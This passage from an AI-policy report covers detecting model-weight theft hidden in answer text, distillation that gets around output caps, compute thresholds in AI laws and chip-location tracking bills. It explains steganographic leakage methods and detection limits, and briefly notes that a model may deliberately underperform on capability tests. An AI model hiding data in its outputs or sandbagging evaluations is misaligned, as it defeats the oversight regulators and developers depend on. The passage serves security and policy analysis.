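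A thief could also hide weights inside ordinary-looking answers by choosing between plausible words according to a code. Re-running the answers with the same seed limits how much can be hidden this way without detection. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the limit was less than 0.5% of the outgoing capacity. With about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. With the same slowdown, 1.4 TB of weights would take about 280 days, and the compressed version 70 days.

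The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and its introduction as 0.01%. At a million checks a day, the first rate could mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses false alarms with a test that can run continuously while keeping the chance of ever raising one below a chosen level. The test failed to detect some attacks within 250 responses when they hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, copying a large model would be slow, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens.

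Distillation gets around these protections. The 16 billion tokens estimated earlier for the exchanges in Anthropic's first report would take about 32 GB, or 2% of the size of the weights in this example. They left the data centre as normal answers to customers, so a cap couldn't have blocked them without blocking legitimate users. An intruder who controlled the chips could also train a small student model inside the data centre and steal that instead. A 4-bit student with 30 billion parameters would take only 33 hours to copy at 1 megabit per second.

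### Thresholds on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

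*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that thresholds on training compute place little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can train frontier models. Before training begins, a company also knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a regulator can act before the model exists.

The problem is that models with very different abilities can take similar amounts of compute, and the other way round. The estimates below multiply active parameters by training tokens by six, and assume 30 trillion tokens for the two Llama 4 models:

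| Model | Training operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10²³ | no | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |

None of these models reaches 10²⁶. If McCandlish's figure includes all stages of training, most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Developers have learned to get more from each operation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer capable models over time.

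Distillation makes training compute understate a model's ability even more. Maverick learned from Behemoth, which is above the EU threshold, but Maverick is below it if regulators count only its own training. Overtraining has the opposite effect. The 21-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be only as good as Chinchilla but take nearly three times as much training compute, which would overstate its ability. Training compute also doesn't measure how cheaply a company could run the model.

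A model can also become more capable after training by reasoning for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the thresholds it examined covers inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier ability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute on inference, which needs no extra training.

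*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra compute brings diminishing returns and that developers with much smaller budgets may therefore come close to the frontier. If so, lowering the thresholds would cover many more developers, and regulators would lose the advantage of having only a few companies to oversee.

### What a law could measure instead

Capability thresholds are the most closely related to risk. A law could require safeguards for any model that gives substantial help with building biological weapons, however much compute its training took. But a regulator can't test a model until it exists, and the result depends on how long the model is allowed to reason during the test. A model may also deliberately underperform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full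 ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

Spending thresholds are easier to apply but become outdated quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a threshold of $100 million in training costs. At the chip prices given earlier and 40% of rated 8-bit speed, 10²⁶ operations cost about $69 million on H100s and $31 million on GB200 racks. With each new generation of chips, developers could do more training before reaching a fixed spending threshold. Spending thresholds also have the same weakness as compute thresholds when applied to distilled models.

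A threshold on deployment would count users, tokens served or the computing power used for inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any compute-based measure of a model's performance should include inference. A deployment threshold would suit harms that grow with the number of copies running, and regulators could estimate a company's capacity from the total memory bandwidth of its chips. But it would miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally. It would also be hard to apply to models with downloadable weights, because their developers don't know how many copies other people run.

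Because of these weaknesses, training compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. A regulator could use it to identify developers in advance, then base safeguards on tests of what their models can do. The law could also cover every model from a developer that has passed the threshold once, which would include both Maverick and Behemoth. Such a law would still miss a model that another company distilled without permission.

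### American bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, has the narrower aim of helping American officials find out whether exported AI chips have been smuggled to China or other restricted destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that operators could prove a chip's location through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself.

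To check a chip's location, trusted servers in known places would send it a message and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than about 1,000 km away. Using several servers could narrow down the area. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could defeat the check by copying the chip's secret key to a device somewhere else, so even the chip's owner must be unable to read the key.

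In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA didn't put this in writing or respond when reporters asked.

In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. Rehman, who reports having no legal background, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose the kind. One option is "periodic" inspections, which an operator might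 be able to predict. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, so that operators can't move chips or other evidence beforehand.

Even reliable tracking would only enforce a rule about where chips may go. A rack in an approved country could still train a forbidden model or serve customers in a country that isn't allowed to buy the rack.
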